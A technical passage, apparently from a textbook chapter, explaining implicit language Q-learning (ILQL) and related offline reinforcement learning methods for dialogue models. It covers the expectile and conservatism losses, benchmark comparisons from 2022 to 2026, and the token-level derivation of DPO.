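Training alternates between the two losses. Each round passes the improved $V$ one step further back through the log, so a state's value can reflect a path that joins a good beginning in one record to a good ending in another. Kostrikov and colleagues call this stitching and illustrate it with a small U-shaped maze and a log of one perfect route and 99 random walks. Values from a single-step method fell to zero a short way from the goal, while IQL's values with $\tau = 0.95$ closely matched the optimal values.

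In the larger tests, stitching mattered most when the data contained few near-optimal examples. On six datasets in which a simulated robot had to cross a maze, most of them with few or no near-perfect routes, IQL's scores totalled 378, compared with 304 for conservative Q-learning and 125 for a single-step method. On nine running and hopping datasets, which contain many near-optimal records, the three methods had similar totals of 692, 699 and 685 respectively. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses IQL to explain how a method can improve on its data without maximising over unsupported actions.

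An expectile can still overestimate values when the Q-values are noisy, because it gives more weight to those that are too high. If every true value is 0 and the estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the 0.9-expectile is 0.86, compared with about 4 for the maximum over 20,000 tokens in the earlier calculation. IQL's errors should also be smaller, since they all concern actions whose estimates training can correct.

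To counter the remaining bias, Kostrikov and colleagues train two Q-functions and use the lower estimate. If the two functions' errors were independent, this would reduce the bias from 0.86 to about 0.13. In the conference version of the paper (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2022), they report that using the lower estimate is crucial at $\tau = 0.9$.

### From robot movements to tokens

Snell and colleagues kept both losses and applied them to GPT-2 small. The value network is a transformer with three output heads. Two are Q heads that each output one value for every token in the vocabulary, and the third outputs a single $V$ for the text so far. Each head is a small two-layer network. A target copy of the whole value network moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current parameters at each update.

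IQL trains on single transitions drawn at random. For text, a single transition would hide most of the conversation, so ILQL trains on whole sequences and predicts the values at each position from the full history $h_i$. This is cheap because a transformer can process every position in a logged text at once, with each position seeing only the tokens before it. One loss covers both value functions:

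$$L_{Q,V}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\sum_i \left(r_i + \gamma V_\theta(h_{i+1}) - Q_\theta(h_i,a_i)\right)^2 + L_2^\tau\left(Q_{\bar\theta}(h_i,a_i) - V_\theta(h_i)\right)\right]$$

Here $Q_{\bar\theta}$ is the lower of the two target heads' estimates. If a seller in the log wrote "I can do 100", the value of "100" after "I can do" moves towards $V$ of "I can do 100". $V$ of "I can do" moves towards an upper expectile of the values of the tokens that sellers wrote in similar places. Neither update uses the values of the thousands of tokens that nobody wrote there. When the seller's turn ends, the buyer's logged answer is added to the history.

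In all of Snell and colleagues' tasks, the reward arrives only at the end of a turn. Their discount factor is 0.99 per token, so the first token of a ten-token reply receives about 90 per cent of the value of the next turn. In the chatbots of Jaques and colleagues, the same token received about 0.1 per cent. ILQL can therefore plan over several turns, but its errors can also spread across those turns.

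Splitting a reply into tokens also changes how optimistic the expectile is. Suppose a reply worth 10 requires three unusual choices in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, so that its overall probability is 0.001, and every other reply is worth 0. Treating the reply as a single action at $\tau = 0.9$ would give the state a value of 0.09, as above. Treating it as three token choices halves the value at each one, giving 1.25, while a single-step method would give 0.01. At the same $\tau$, a token-level method therefore comes much closer to a true maximum than one that treats whole replies as single actions. Snell and colleagues tried values of $\tau$ from 0.7 to 0.9 for dialogue and the word-guessing game Wordle, and used 0.6 for writing Reddit comments.

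### A penalty that is an ordinary language-model loss

The combined loss does nothing to control the Q-values of tokens that are missing from the log. Those values don't affect the training targets, but they matter when the model generates text. ILQL adds the conservatism penalty from conservative Q-learning:

$$-\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \frac{e^{Q_\theta(h_i,a_i)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q_\theta(h_i,b)}}\right]$$

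Kumar and colleagues derived the conservative Q-learning (CQL) penalty by finding the distribution over actions that maximizes the expected Q-value, subject to a KL penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution. This distribution weights each action in proportion to $e^{Q}$, and lowering the Q-values under it produces the log-sum-exp term.

The fraction inside the logarithm is a softmax over the Q-values, so the penalty is the negative log probability of the token that came next. This is the cross-entropy loss used in ordinary language-model training. The program can compute the sum in the softmax denominator exactly because the vocabulary is finite and the Q head already outputs a value for every token. With continuous actions, such as robot movements, it would have to estimate the sum from samples.

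Minimising the penalty alone would make the Q-values equal to the log probabilities of the behaviour policy, plus a constant. The squared loss pulls the Q-values of the logged tokens back towards their expected rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

A large $\alpha$ can make a good but unusual choice look worse than a common one. For example, people might choose one token 90 per cent of the time in some context and another 10 per cent of the time, with target values of 0 and 2 respectively. If the program stored each Q-value separately and held the targets fixed, an $\alpha$ of 1 would bring the Q-values to about 0.2 and 0.1, so the better token would look slightly worse. With an $\alpha$ of 0.25, the better token's Q-value would be higher by about 1.1, and with 0.0001 it would be higher by almost the full 2.

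Snell and colleagues used a weight of 1.0 for Visual Dialogue, in which a bot asks questions so that a program can identify a hidden picture, 0.25 for Reddit and 0.0001 for Wordle. They tuned these weights by hand and found that the exact setting was not very important. The calculation suggests that it could be important where the best choices are rare, although a real network shares its parameters across contexts and may not settle at the calculated values.

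### Steering a supervised model

To generate text, ILQL needs a second language model, trained by ordinary supervised learning to imitate the bot's side of the log. This model supplies $\pi_\beta(a|h)$, an estimate of the behaviour policy. Its training is independent of the value network's, whereas KL-control has to look up the prior's probabilities while it learns its values. At each token, the program adds a multiple of the advantage $Q - V$ to the supervised model's score and rescales the results into probabilities:

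$$\pi(a|h) \propto \pi_\beta(a|h)\, e^{\beta\left(Q(h,a) - V(h)\right)}$$

The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the values steer the text. At $\beta = 0$ the bot simply imitates the log.

Suppose the seller has written "I can do" and there are only three possible next tokens. Let $V$ be 6 and $\beta$ be 0.5.

| Next token | Supervised probability | Q-value | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
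| "120" | 0.60 | 3.1 | 0.23 | 0.155 |
| "100" | 0.38 | 7.4 | 2.01 | 0.844 |
| "lamp" | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The value network reverses the supervised model's preference for the higher price and nearly rules out the nonsensical token.

Subtracting $V$ does not change the final probabilities, because $V$ is the same for all three tokens and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. ILQL needs $V$ for training, but $\pi_\beta$ and $Q$ alone are enough to generate the same text. Without $V$, the formula is G-learning's, with $\beta$ in place of $1/c$.

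G-learning, however, computes its values for a policy that will continue to incur the same KL penalty. ILQL chooses $\tau$ before training and $\beta$ afterwards, so its values describe a future policy that may be better or worse than the one that generates the text. Because $\beta$ is chosen after training, one trained network can serve many settings of it. Snell and colleagues varied $\beta$ in this way when generating Reddit comments, and a higher $\beta$ generally brought more reward and less varied text.

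### The policy that ILQL does not train

IQL instead obtains its policy through advantage-weighted regression, which trains a separate network to imitate the logged actions and weights each one by $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$, so that good actions count for more. Even this last stage uses only logged actions. A language model trained this way could generate text without a value network.

Snell and colleagues found advantage-weighted regression somewhat unstable for language models and attribute this to the weights, which probably make the training updates too variable. At $\beta = 4$, an example with an advantage of 1 has a weight of 55, and one with an advantage of −1 has a weight of 0.02. At $\beta = 16$, an advantage of 1 gives a weight of nearly 9 million, so one token can determine the update for a whole batch. Kostrikov and colleagues had capped the weights at 100 in their robot experiments. In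 Snell and colleagues' tests, the method worked reasonably well at $\beta = 4$ but failed at 8 and 16. Every new $\beta$ also required training the policy again.

Dropping IQL's policy-extraction step makes ILQL more stable, but ILQL loses part of IQL's protection against wrong value estimates. IQL never uses the value of an action outside the dataset, either in training or in policy extraction, but ILQL uses the value of every token in the vocabulary each time it generates one.

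### Where extrapolation error returns

In the three-token example, suppose the network wrongly gave "lamp" a Q-value of 11. Its multiplier would be 12.2 instead of 0.05, and its probability would rise from 0.1 per cent to 21 per cent. At $\beta = 4$, the bot would write "lamp" almost every time. The error could not have entered the training targets, because nobody in the log wrote "lamp" there, but the two value losses would not have corrected it either.

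Snell and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the supervised model, which gives a little probability to tokens that people would almost never write. As with KL-control, a token's low prior probability offsets a falsely high value only up to a limit, here set by $\beta$. A token with a probability of one in a million has a serious chance of being chosen once its false advantage reaches about $13.8/\beta$, which is 3.5 points at $\beta = 4$ and 0.9 points at $\beta = 16$. In Wordle, where a whole game scores between −6 and 0, an error of 0.9 is not large.

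The conservatism penalty lowers such values during training. Another remedy is top-p filtering, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability, and removes the rest before the values are applied. With a total of 0.95, it would keep "120" and "100" and discard "lamp", whatever its Q-value. Lowering the temperature of the supervised model, which makes its likely tokens even more likely, has a milder effect. Snell and colleagues report that both approaches often worked, but they preferred the penalty because it left less to tune during generation. Filtering prevents rare nonsense more reliably, but it also removes rare words that would have helped.

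The Wordle results of Snell and colleagues show how much the supervised model contributes. Always choosing the token with the highest Q-value, without using the supervised model, lost every game at every $\tau$ they tried. With the supervised model included, the same value networks averaged between two and three wrong guesses per game. In Visual Dialogue, the Q-values worked well alone. A likely reason is that $\alpha$ was 1.0 in Visual Dialogue but only 0.0001 in Wordle, since a strong penalty makes the Q-values reflect much of the supervised model's preferences. But the tasks differ in other ways too, and Snell and colleagues did not vary $\alpha$ alone.

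Neither remedy fully covers conversations that diverge from the logged data. The penalty acts only on histories in that data, so after a few unusual tokens, or an unusual answer from the buyer, the bot has to rely on the network having learned to give nonsense low ratings in general.

### When each conversation happens only once

To separate choice from luck, IQL assumes that $Q$ averages over many outcomes of the same action. But any given long conversation usually appears only once in a log, with one reply from the other speaker, so $Q$ averages over outcomes only to the extent that the network generalizes across similar conversations.

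Suppose ten sellers in the log offered similar phones for 120 dollars in slightly different words, and eight buyers accepted while two walked away. If the Q head generalises across the ten cases, it predicts about 3.1 for each. If it memorises them, it predicts 8.9 for eight and −20 for two. A V head that does not distinguish the ten contexts then takes an expectile over those predictions. At $\tau = 0.9$ the result is 8.1, the same inflated figure that the separate $V$ was supposed to prevent. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.6 reduces the result to 4.8.

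If the V head also memorised every history, there would be no inflation, but no improvement either. With one logged action per context, the expectile equals that action's value for any $\tau$, so the method reduces to SARSA. Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for robots, whose continuous movements never repeat exactly. They found that learned values still rose with $\tau$, and they credit this to generalisation by the network.

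ILQL therefore works best when $V$ groups similar contexts, so that it can compare what different people did in them, and $Q$ groups them at least as broadly, so that it can average out luck. Sharing one transformer between the heads may help, because both start from the same internal representation of the text. Reddit comments are also an easier case than bargaining, because each comment ends the episode, so the only luck is in its reward, and the dataset has 4 million examples to average over.

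### What it costs

Training involves three transformers: the supervised model, the value network and the value network's target copy. The target copy needs no gradients, but it takes up memory and has to process every batch. Generation runs both the supervised model and the value network for each token. Snell and colleagues report that training takes about twice as long as supervised learning. Every model in their experiments trained on a single GPU in at most three days.

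ILQL requires less computation than methods that generate text during training or compare several replies. When Snell and colleagues reproduced CHAI on Visual Dialogue, generating its stored replies took more than 30 hours on one GPU. ILQL doesn't need that step. It also completed a dialogue in 5.1 seconds, compared with 12.1 seconds for their version of CHAI.

Much of the extra memory and computation comes from keeping the models separate. The open-source library trlx puts the value heads and the language model's output on one shared transformer and copies only the Q heads as targets. It can also freeze some or all of the transformer's layers. Its loss includes the cross-entropy penalty and an advantage-weighted term for the language model, the kind of training that Snell and colleagues had dropped. Sharing the transformer saves memory and computation, but learning values also changes the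 model that generates the text unless the shared layers are frozen.

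## What bootstrapping added in tests, 2022 to 2026

ILQL is worth its extra complexity only if it finds better behaviour than two simpler methods. The single-step method learns only the value of the logged behaviour. Filtered fine-tuning uses no value estimates and trains a language model to imitate only the highest-scoring conversations.

### When an average misleads

Snell and colleagues explain the case for ILQL with a hypothetical dataset of film reviews. Good reviews tend to begin "The movie was" and bad ones "The movie wasn't", but the very best also begin "The movie wasn't". Suppose every "was" review is worth 4, while nine in ten "wasn't" reviews are worth 0 and the rest are worth 10. A single-step method gives "wasn't" its average value of 1, so it writes "was". With τ at 0.9, ILQL gives "wasn't" a value of 5, chooses it, and can then steer towards the ending worth 10. With τ at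 0.8, the value is only 3.1, so ILQL also writes "was".

Filtered fine-tuning would also solve this example, because the log contains the best review in full. It has more trouble when no single record is good throughout. A method can stitch a good opening from one conversation to a good ending from another only if the two conversations reach a common state.

Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, doubt that dialogue text allows this. Every sequence of tokens produces a different history, so the possible texts form a tree whose branches never rejoin. They therefore expect ILQL to do about as well as a decision transformer, a language model trained to imitate the log with each record's reward included in its input. When the model generates text, its input specifies a high reward.

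The argument is correct for exact histories, but ILQL already relies on its network to generalise across similar ones. It can stitch conversations together to the extent that the network does this, for example by treating two buyers who refused $120 in different words as being in much the same position.

### Wordle, with invented and human games

Snell and colleagues built a version of the film-review problem in Wordle. The player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word, learns from coloured squares which letters are right, and loses a point for each wrong guess. Of the logged games, 9 per cent came from a strong player who always picks the most informative word, 45.5 per cent from a saboteur who copies the strong player's first two guesses and then repeats them, and the rest from a mediocre player who guesses at random half the time. Only about one in six of the logged games that start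 with the strong player's opening continues well, so the opening looks poor on average.

Snell and colleagues report that ILQL gave the optimal actions higher Q-values more often than the single-step method did. The paper's text labels the intermediate states inconsistently, but the result is clear from the plot's caption. They compared only Q-values on this dataset, not game scores. The log also contains the strong player's complete games, so a good filter could have found many of them.

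The second Wordle dataset came from 214,930 games posted on Twitter. The posts show only the colours, so the researchers filled in matching words from a list of 200. Plain imitation averaged −2.61 points, filtered fine-tuning −2.38, the single-step method −2.23 and ILQL −2.13, while the strong player scored −1.75. ILQL's lead over the single-step method is a tenth of a guess and depends on the settings. Of the nine ILQL settings that used the supervised model, four beat the best single-step result and four did worse.

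The single-step method in these experiments is ILQL with τ set to 0.5. It still bootstraps, but from average values, so the comparison measures what the upper expectile adds, not what bootstrapping adds over learning from observed returns.

### Questions about a hidden picture

In Visual Dialogue, a simulated partner answers the bot's questions about a hidden picture. The bot loses a point each turn until another model, given the conversation, ranks the true picture above half of the pictures it initially ranked higher. Snell and colleagues also tried a reward that subtracts 2 points whenever the partner answers exactly "yes" or "no", and a stricter one that also penalises uninformative answers such as "I can't tell".

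| Reward | Imitation | Filtered fine-tuning | Single-step | ILQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −5.25 ± 0.13 | −5.07 ± 0.13 | −5.14 ± 0.13 | −5.21 ± 0.13 |
| Yes/no penalty | −10.85 ± 0.27 | −7.48 ± 0.21 | −5.91 ± 0.14 | −5.57 ± 0.13 |
| Stricter penalty | −15.16 ± 0.35 | −9.13 ± 0.22 | −7.63 ± 0.20 | −6.57 ± 0.18 |

With the standard reward, no method clearly improved on imitation, because the people in the log already asked useful questions. They also asked many yes/no questions, so there was much more room for improvement when the reward penalised those. The single-step method achieved 94 per cent of ILQL's gain over imitation with the yes/no penalty and 88 per cent with the stricter penalty.

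The ± figures are consistent with one standard error. If that is what they are, ILQL's lead of 0.34 over the single-step method with the yes/no penalty could be due to chance, especially since the paper reports the best of several settings for each method. The lead of 1.06 with the stricter penalty is much more convincing. All twelve ILQL settings beat the single-step method at the same steering strength β.

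The upper expectile therefore helped most when the logged behaviour was least suited to the reward. This pattern probably has a limit, because ILQL can learn only from questions in the logged data. Snell and colleagues warn that ILQL may not be effective on highly suboptimal data.

### Comparing the parts of the method

Most of the ablations use the yes/no penalty. The table shows each method's best score and the standard deviation of its scores across the settings the researchers tried.

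| Method | Best score | Spread across settings |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.57 | 0.46 |
| CHAI | −5.57 | 1.11 |
| ILQL, whole replies | −5.89 | 0.51 |
| Single-step | −5.91 | 0.35 |
| ILQL with advantage-weighted regression | −5.96 | 2.82 |
| Decision transformer | −6.70 | 1.15 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −7.32 | 1.98 |
| Single-step, whole replies | −7.35 | 0.21 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −7.48 | 0.72 |
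| ILQL with GOLD | −7.58 | 0.61 |
| Ψ-learning | −10.05 | 0.60 |

The comparison with conservative Q-learning is the most informative for the problem of unlogged text. Snell and colleagues made this version identical to ILQL except that its target takes the maximum over the whole vocabulary. That change lowered the score by 1.75 points, to below the single-step method's, even with the conservatism penalty in place. On this task, then, bootstrapping from unlogged tokens hurt the score more than having no upper expectile. The penalty also needed careful tuning. The best score was −7.32 with a weight of 1, but below −10 with a weight of 0.1 or 10.

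When Snell and colleagues tested Ψ-learning, the method used for the 2019 chatbots, it was unstable and often produced incomprehensible text. They acknowledge that more tuning might have helped. Their discount factor of 0.99, compared with 0.5 for the chatbots, may also have contributed to the instability.

CHAI matched ILQL only when it chose among 16 candidate replies. With the same penalty weight, it scored −7.03 with four candidates and −5.87 with eight. This fits the earlier calculation that a critic helps little if good replies rarely appear among its candidates. ILQL's whole-reply version did slightly worse than its token version and took 22 seconds per dialogue instead of 5. The whole-reply version also lacked the conservatism penalty, so the gap does not isolate the effect of choosing whole replies.

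When each action was a whole reply, ILQL beat the single-step method by 1.46 points, about four times its lead when each action was a token. The experiments do not show why, but the difference suggests that the benefit of bootstrapping from better-than-average values depends on the choice of action.

How a method turned values into text mattered as much as how it learned them. At its best setting, advantage-weighted regression nearly matched ILQL, but its failures at higher β gave it the widest spread in the table. GOLD, which trains a new policy on logged text with a policy-gradient method, lost two points even though it used the same learned values.

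### Reddit comments and the cost of a perfect score

Writing a single Reddit comment involves no planning across turns. In the toxicity test, an automatic filter gave each comment a reward of 0, −5 or −10. ILQL and the single-step method both scored a perfect 0.0, compared with −0.74 for filtered fine-tuning and −3.51 for imitation.

A bot can avoid toxicity by writing very little. The single-step method's comments at the highest β were probably empty, because they scored zero on BERTScore, a measure of similarity to human text on which almost any English sentence scores far above zero. It is fairer to compare policies with similar entropy, a measure of variety. ILQL at β = 8 had about the same entropy as filtered fine-tuning and scored −0.12, so learned values helped. The single-step method offered a similar trade-off between variety and toxicity, so most of this benefit came from having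 values rather than from the upper expectile.

Snell and colleagues attribute the advantage over filtering to noisy rewards. A filter keeps a bad comment that happened to get a good label, while a value function averages over similar comments. To test this, they randomly relabelled moderately toxic comments as either harmless or highly toxic. Filtered fine-tuning fell to −1.61, while both value-based methods could still reach 0.0. In a small study, human raters called 12 of 158 comments from the filtered model toxic, and 4 of 164 from ILQL at β = 4.

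The results for upvotes are harder to interpret. Rewards were 10 for a comment with positive upvotes and 0 otherwise, and a separate model predicted the upvotes of new comments. When trained on real upvotes, ILQL scored 9.83 and the single-step method 6.23. But ILQL reached that score only at β = 32, where its entropy was just 0.18 nats, about the same as writing one comment 95 per cent of the time and a second one otherwise. At β = 1 the two methods were nearly equal, with ILQL at 6.29 and the single-step method at 6.23.

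With stronger steering, the single-step method also produced almost no variety, but at β = 8 it scored just 0.09. A bot that always writes the same comment can score close to 10 or close to 0, depending on how the upvote model classifies that comment. Chance may therefore explain much of the 3.6-point gap, especially since ILQL's τ on this task was 0.6, barely above the single-step method's 0.5. Filtered fine-tuning scored 7.06 with far more variety than either, so it is the better choice for a bot that should not repeat itself.

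### Bootstrapping against observed returns

*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) compared ILQL with a Monte Carlo method, which does not bootstrap. The Monte Carlo method trains the Q-network to predict the reward that followed each logged token, up to the end of the episode. No value estimate enters the target, so one wrong estimate cannot corrupt another. But each target includes the effects of all the luck and mistakes in the rest of that episode.

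The benchmark has eight tasks. Five are text games: a maze, navigation through a house, Wordle, chess and chess endgames. The other three are dialogues in which the bot plays 20 Questions, guesses its partner's home city or sells a car. The maze and the house each have two versions, only one of which gives the player's location. The comparison also includes PPO (proximal policy optimisation), in which the model generates its own text during training and learns from the resulting rewards.

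Each score is scaled so that 0 is the worst possible result, 50 is the average in the logged data and 100 is the best possible result. The scores are from the 2023 version of the benchmark, although a later version appeared at ICML in 2025.

| Task | Filtered fine-tuning | Monte Carlo | ILQL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, location shown | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Maze, location hidden | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 |
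| House, location shown | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| House, location hidden | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| Wordle | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
| Chess | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
| Chess endgames | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| 20 Questions | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Car Dealer | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

The maze gives the clearest evidence that bootstrapping can stitch records together. Abdulhai and colleagues divided it into sections and kept each logged route within one section, so no record showed how to reach the goal from far away. ILQL nevertheless solved the maze almost perfectly when the text included the player's coordinates, which show when two routes pass through the same place. With the location hidden, its score fell to 76.3, but it still led by a wide margin.

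The Monte Carlo method did better than ILQL on all three dialogue tasks. On the car dealer task, ILQL scored below the average of its training data and below filtered fine-tuning. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping may be harder to scale to complex text. This fits the dialogue results but not those from the chess endgames, where the text is short lines of notation and ILQL also did worse than the Monte Carlo method.

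The argument about trees may also explain the dialogue results. Conversations rarely reach a recognisable common state, so bootstrapping has fewer chances to combine them, but its errors still pass through every token of every turn. With 100,000 logged conversations for each guessing game, the noise in observed returns may also largely average out.

PPO's biggest success was in the endgames, where it could try moves and learn from the results. It did worse than ILQL in both mazes and in Wordle, and worse than the Monte Carlo method in all three dialogues. Abdulhai and colleagues report unstable training and limited PPO to fewer than 100,000 samples, so they may have underestimated what it could achieve with more samples. The score table has no margins of error, so small differences, such as those in chess, should carry little weight.

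### Choosing a single reply

Sodhi and colleagues tested offline methods on single replies in three datasets of service dialogues. The reward was 1 if the bot's reply was close enough in meaning to the human's, and 0 otherwise. For each context, the training data contained the human reply and five replies from a supervised model.

In this study, ILQL worked better for choosing among the supervised model's replies than for writing its own, so the paper reports only its results as a ranker. On customer-service dialogues, it picked an acceptable reply 28.5 per cent of the time, compared with 26.6 per cent for the filtered model and 25.7 per cent for the decision transformer. On film-ticket dialogues, the decision transformer scored 44.2 per cent and ILQL 43.9. These small and inconsistent differences are compatible with the prediction that stitching would not help. But the study has no Monte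 Carlo or single-step critic, so it cannot establish how much of ILQL's success as a ranker came from bootstrapping.

The simpler methods also wrote better replies than ordinary supervised training did. On the customer-service data, 27.6 per cent of replies were acceptable with supervised training, 30.7 per cent with filtering and 32.1 per cent with the decision transformer. PPO reached only 27.4 per cent and took longer to train. Five people rated replies for 100 contexts and found that the filtered model and the decision transformer came closer to the human replies than the supervised model did, but they did not rate ILQL.

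There was little reason to learn a value for every token when the task was a single reply with an automatic score. A company that wants suggested replies for its call-centre staff could start by training on the highest-scoring replies.

### Synthetic conversations and larger models

In *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations written by a language model can supplement a small log. They trained both Monte Carlo and ILQL learners on two of the benchmark's dialogues and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The language model received the first two steps of a real conversation and wrote the rest, playing both sides.

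BOOST learns a weight for every real and synthetic conversation. It trains one copy of the model on the weighted data and adjusts the weights based on how well that copy fits a small set of real validation conversations. The table compares plain training on real data with BOOST, which also uses synthetic data. The small logs have about a tenth as many examples as the large ones, and each task has its own scale.

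| Task and model | Log | Plain Monte Carlo | Plain ILQL | BOOST, Monte Carlo | BOOST, ILQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen-3.5-9B | Small | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| WebShop, Llama-3-8B | Small | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Car Dealer, GPT-2 | Small | 26.73 | 27.22 | 40.92 | 34.91 |
| 20 Questions, GPT-2 | Small | 1.01 | 0.38 | 3.46 | 0.53 |
| WebShop, Llama-3-8B | Large | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
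| Car Dealer, GPT-2 | Large | 32.27 | 35.33 | 41.42 | 37.36 |
| 20 Questions, GPT-2 | Large | 2.22 | 2.60 | 3.48 | 5.83 |

ILQL led in five of the seven settings with plain training, while the Monte Carlo method led in six with BOOST. Several gaps are within the margins of error, which cover variation between 64 test episodes but not between training runs. The results do not support a fixed ranking. With plain training, ILQL led on Car Dealer, where it had clearly lost in 2023, but this study used fewer dialogues, a different reward and test categories that were absent from the training data.

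The amount of data mattered most in 20 Questions. With BOOST, ILQL's score rose from 0.53 on the small log to 5.83 on the large one, while the Monte Carlo score barely changed. Bootstrapping may have needed the larger log to produce useful estimates, although ILQL showed no such jump in the other two tasks.

Adding synthetic conversations without weights lowered ILQL's score in five of the seven settings, possibly because an upper expectile emphasises conversations that end well, and in a synthetic conversation the language model made up the ending. BOOST's weights seem to correct some of this, since they generally favoured synthetic conversations that resembled real ones. But BOOST also trains the model directly on the validation conversations, which come from the same categories as the test, so part of its lead over plain training may come from this extra data.

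### What simulated partners and small models can establish

A simulator can test every method under the same conditions for thousands of conversations, which is enough to expose failures of the algorithm itself. If a method cannot find a route through a maze that its data make possible, it has failed regardless of how realistic the text is.

Results with simulated speakers are less informative about human conversation. For the two guessing games, Abdulhai and colleagues trained one GPT-2 model to ask questions and another to answer them, then generated the log by having the two talk to each other. The log therefore predicts the test partner's reactions well, whereas real customers differ from one another and from those in an old log. The researchers say they aim to compare algorithms, not to measure how well a bot talks to people.

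A simulated partner may also tolerate behaviour that would annoy a person. In one Visual Dialogue sample, the ILQL bot asks "is there food on table?" twice in a row, and the partner answers "yes" both times. Repetition uses up a turn, but the partner never shows irritation or ends the conversation. In a sample from *LMRL Gym*, a buyer asks for the price of a car and the dealer answers "I'll think about it." Scores from such conversations can rank methods, but they don't show that any of the methods would work with real people.

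The models' small size further limits the conclusions. Snell and colleagues used GPT-2 small, Sodhi and colleagues used models with 82 and 355 million parameters, and Abdulhai and colleagues stayed at or below 1.5 billion. GPT-4, given only a few examples in its prompt, scored 95.7 in 20 Questions and 92.3 in Guess My City, higher than every trained model. Part of the reason may be that the data behind the simulators came from GPT-3.5, a closely related model. But even in 2023, when GPT-4 was released, these tasks left little room to show that value learning could improve a strong model.

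A larger model could make bootstrapping either more or less useful. It should be better at recognising that two differently worded conversations have reached the same point, which would make stitching easier, but it would also start from better behaviour, leaving less to gain. The WebShop results, the only ones in this group with models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, do not settle the question. In plain training, ILQL did better with the small logs and the Monte Carlo method with the large one.

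## Reading values from the model's own probabilities, 2023 to 2026

ILQL's Q-values come from new output heads, which start with random weights. The pretrained output layer already gives "100" a far higher probability than "lamp" after "I can do", but a new head has to learn that difference again. In *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) suggest that Q-learning has disappointed with large language models partly because fine-tuning keeps the model's internal representation of the text but discards the likelihoods it learned in pretraining. They also blame the squared loss, whose targets shift as the value estimates change.

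Sequence Tutor initialized its Q-network with pretrained weights, so training had to turn outputs that represented log probabilities into estimates of expected reward. The methods in this section are attempts to treat the model's probabilities as values from the start.

### What two sets of probabilities reveal

KL-control already contains the necessary equation. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the frozen reference model, or prior, and let $\beta$ be the weight of the KL penalty. This is the $c$ of Sequence Tutor, and it works in the opposite direction to ILQL's $\beta$, so a large value now keeps the policy close to the reference. In this notation, the best policy derived earlier is

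$$\pi^*(a|s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\, e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b|s)\, e^{Q(s,b)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$Q(s,a) - V(s) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}$$

A token's advantage is therefore $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after tuning to its probability before. In the earlier KL-control example, three tokens had values of 0, 1 and 3, and their probabilities moved from 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 to about 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12. The logarithms of the three ratios are −0.52, 0.48 and 2.48, which are the token values minus the state's value of 0.52. The two sets of probabilities are enough to recover the advantages but not the Q-values, because adding the same number to every Q-value leaves the probabilities unchanged.

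The value can also include the prior, as it does in Ψ-learning, the ancestor of these methods. The model's logits (its raw scores), multiplied by $\beta$, then serve as the Q-values. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) use this version and conclude that every language model is the optimal Q-function for some reward. But that reward may be one that nobody wants, so training still has to find the probabilities that correspond to the reward in the data.

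### How the values cancel in DPO

Within a reply, the next state is just the old text plus the new token, so $Q(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1})$. Substituting this into the identity gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Now add up these equations over a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, with a single reward $R$ at the end. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and nothing follows the last token, so its next value is zero. What remains is

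$$R(x,y) = V(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The awkward term is $V(x)$, which depends on every reply the model could give. Two replies to the same prompt share it, however, so subtracting one equation from the other removes it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, puts the resulting difference into the Bradley–Terry model of human choice. In that model, people prefer reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(R_w - R_l)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss is the negative log probability of the choices people actually made:

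$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_D\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the other. The difference in brackets is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, which predicts that 53 per cent of people would choose the first reply. If 90 per cent actually choose it, the ratio between the two probabilities has to change by a factor of about 3.5 billion to match, or about two per token over a 30-token reply.

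The original derivation of DPO treated each reply as a single action. Rafailov and colleagues derived the same loss from the token-level sum above. DPO thus learns a Q-function from fixed data without a value head, a bootstrapped target or a maximum over actions, and this simplicity helped it spread.

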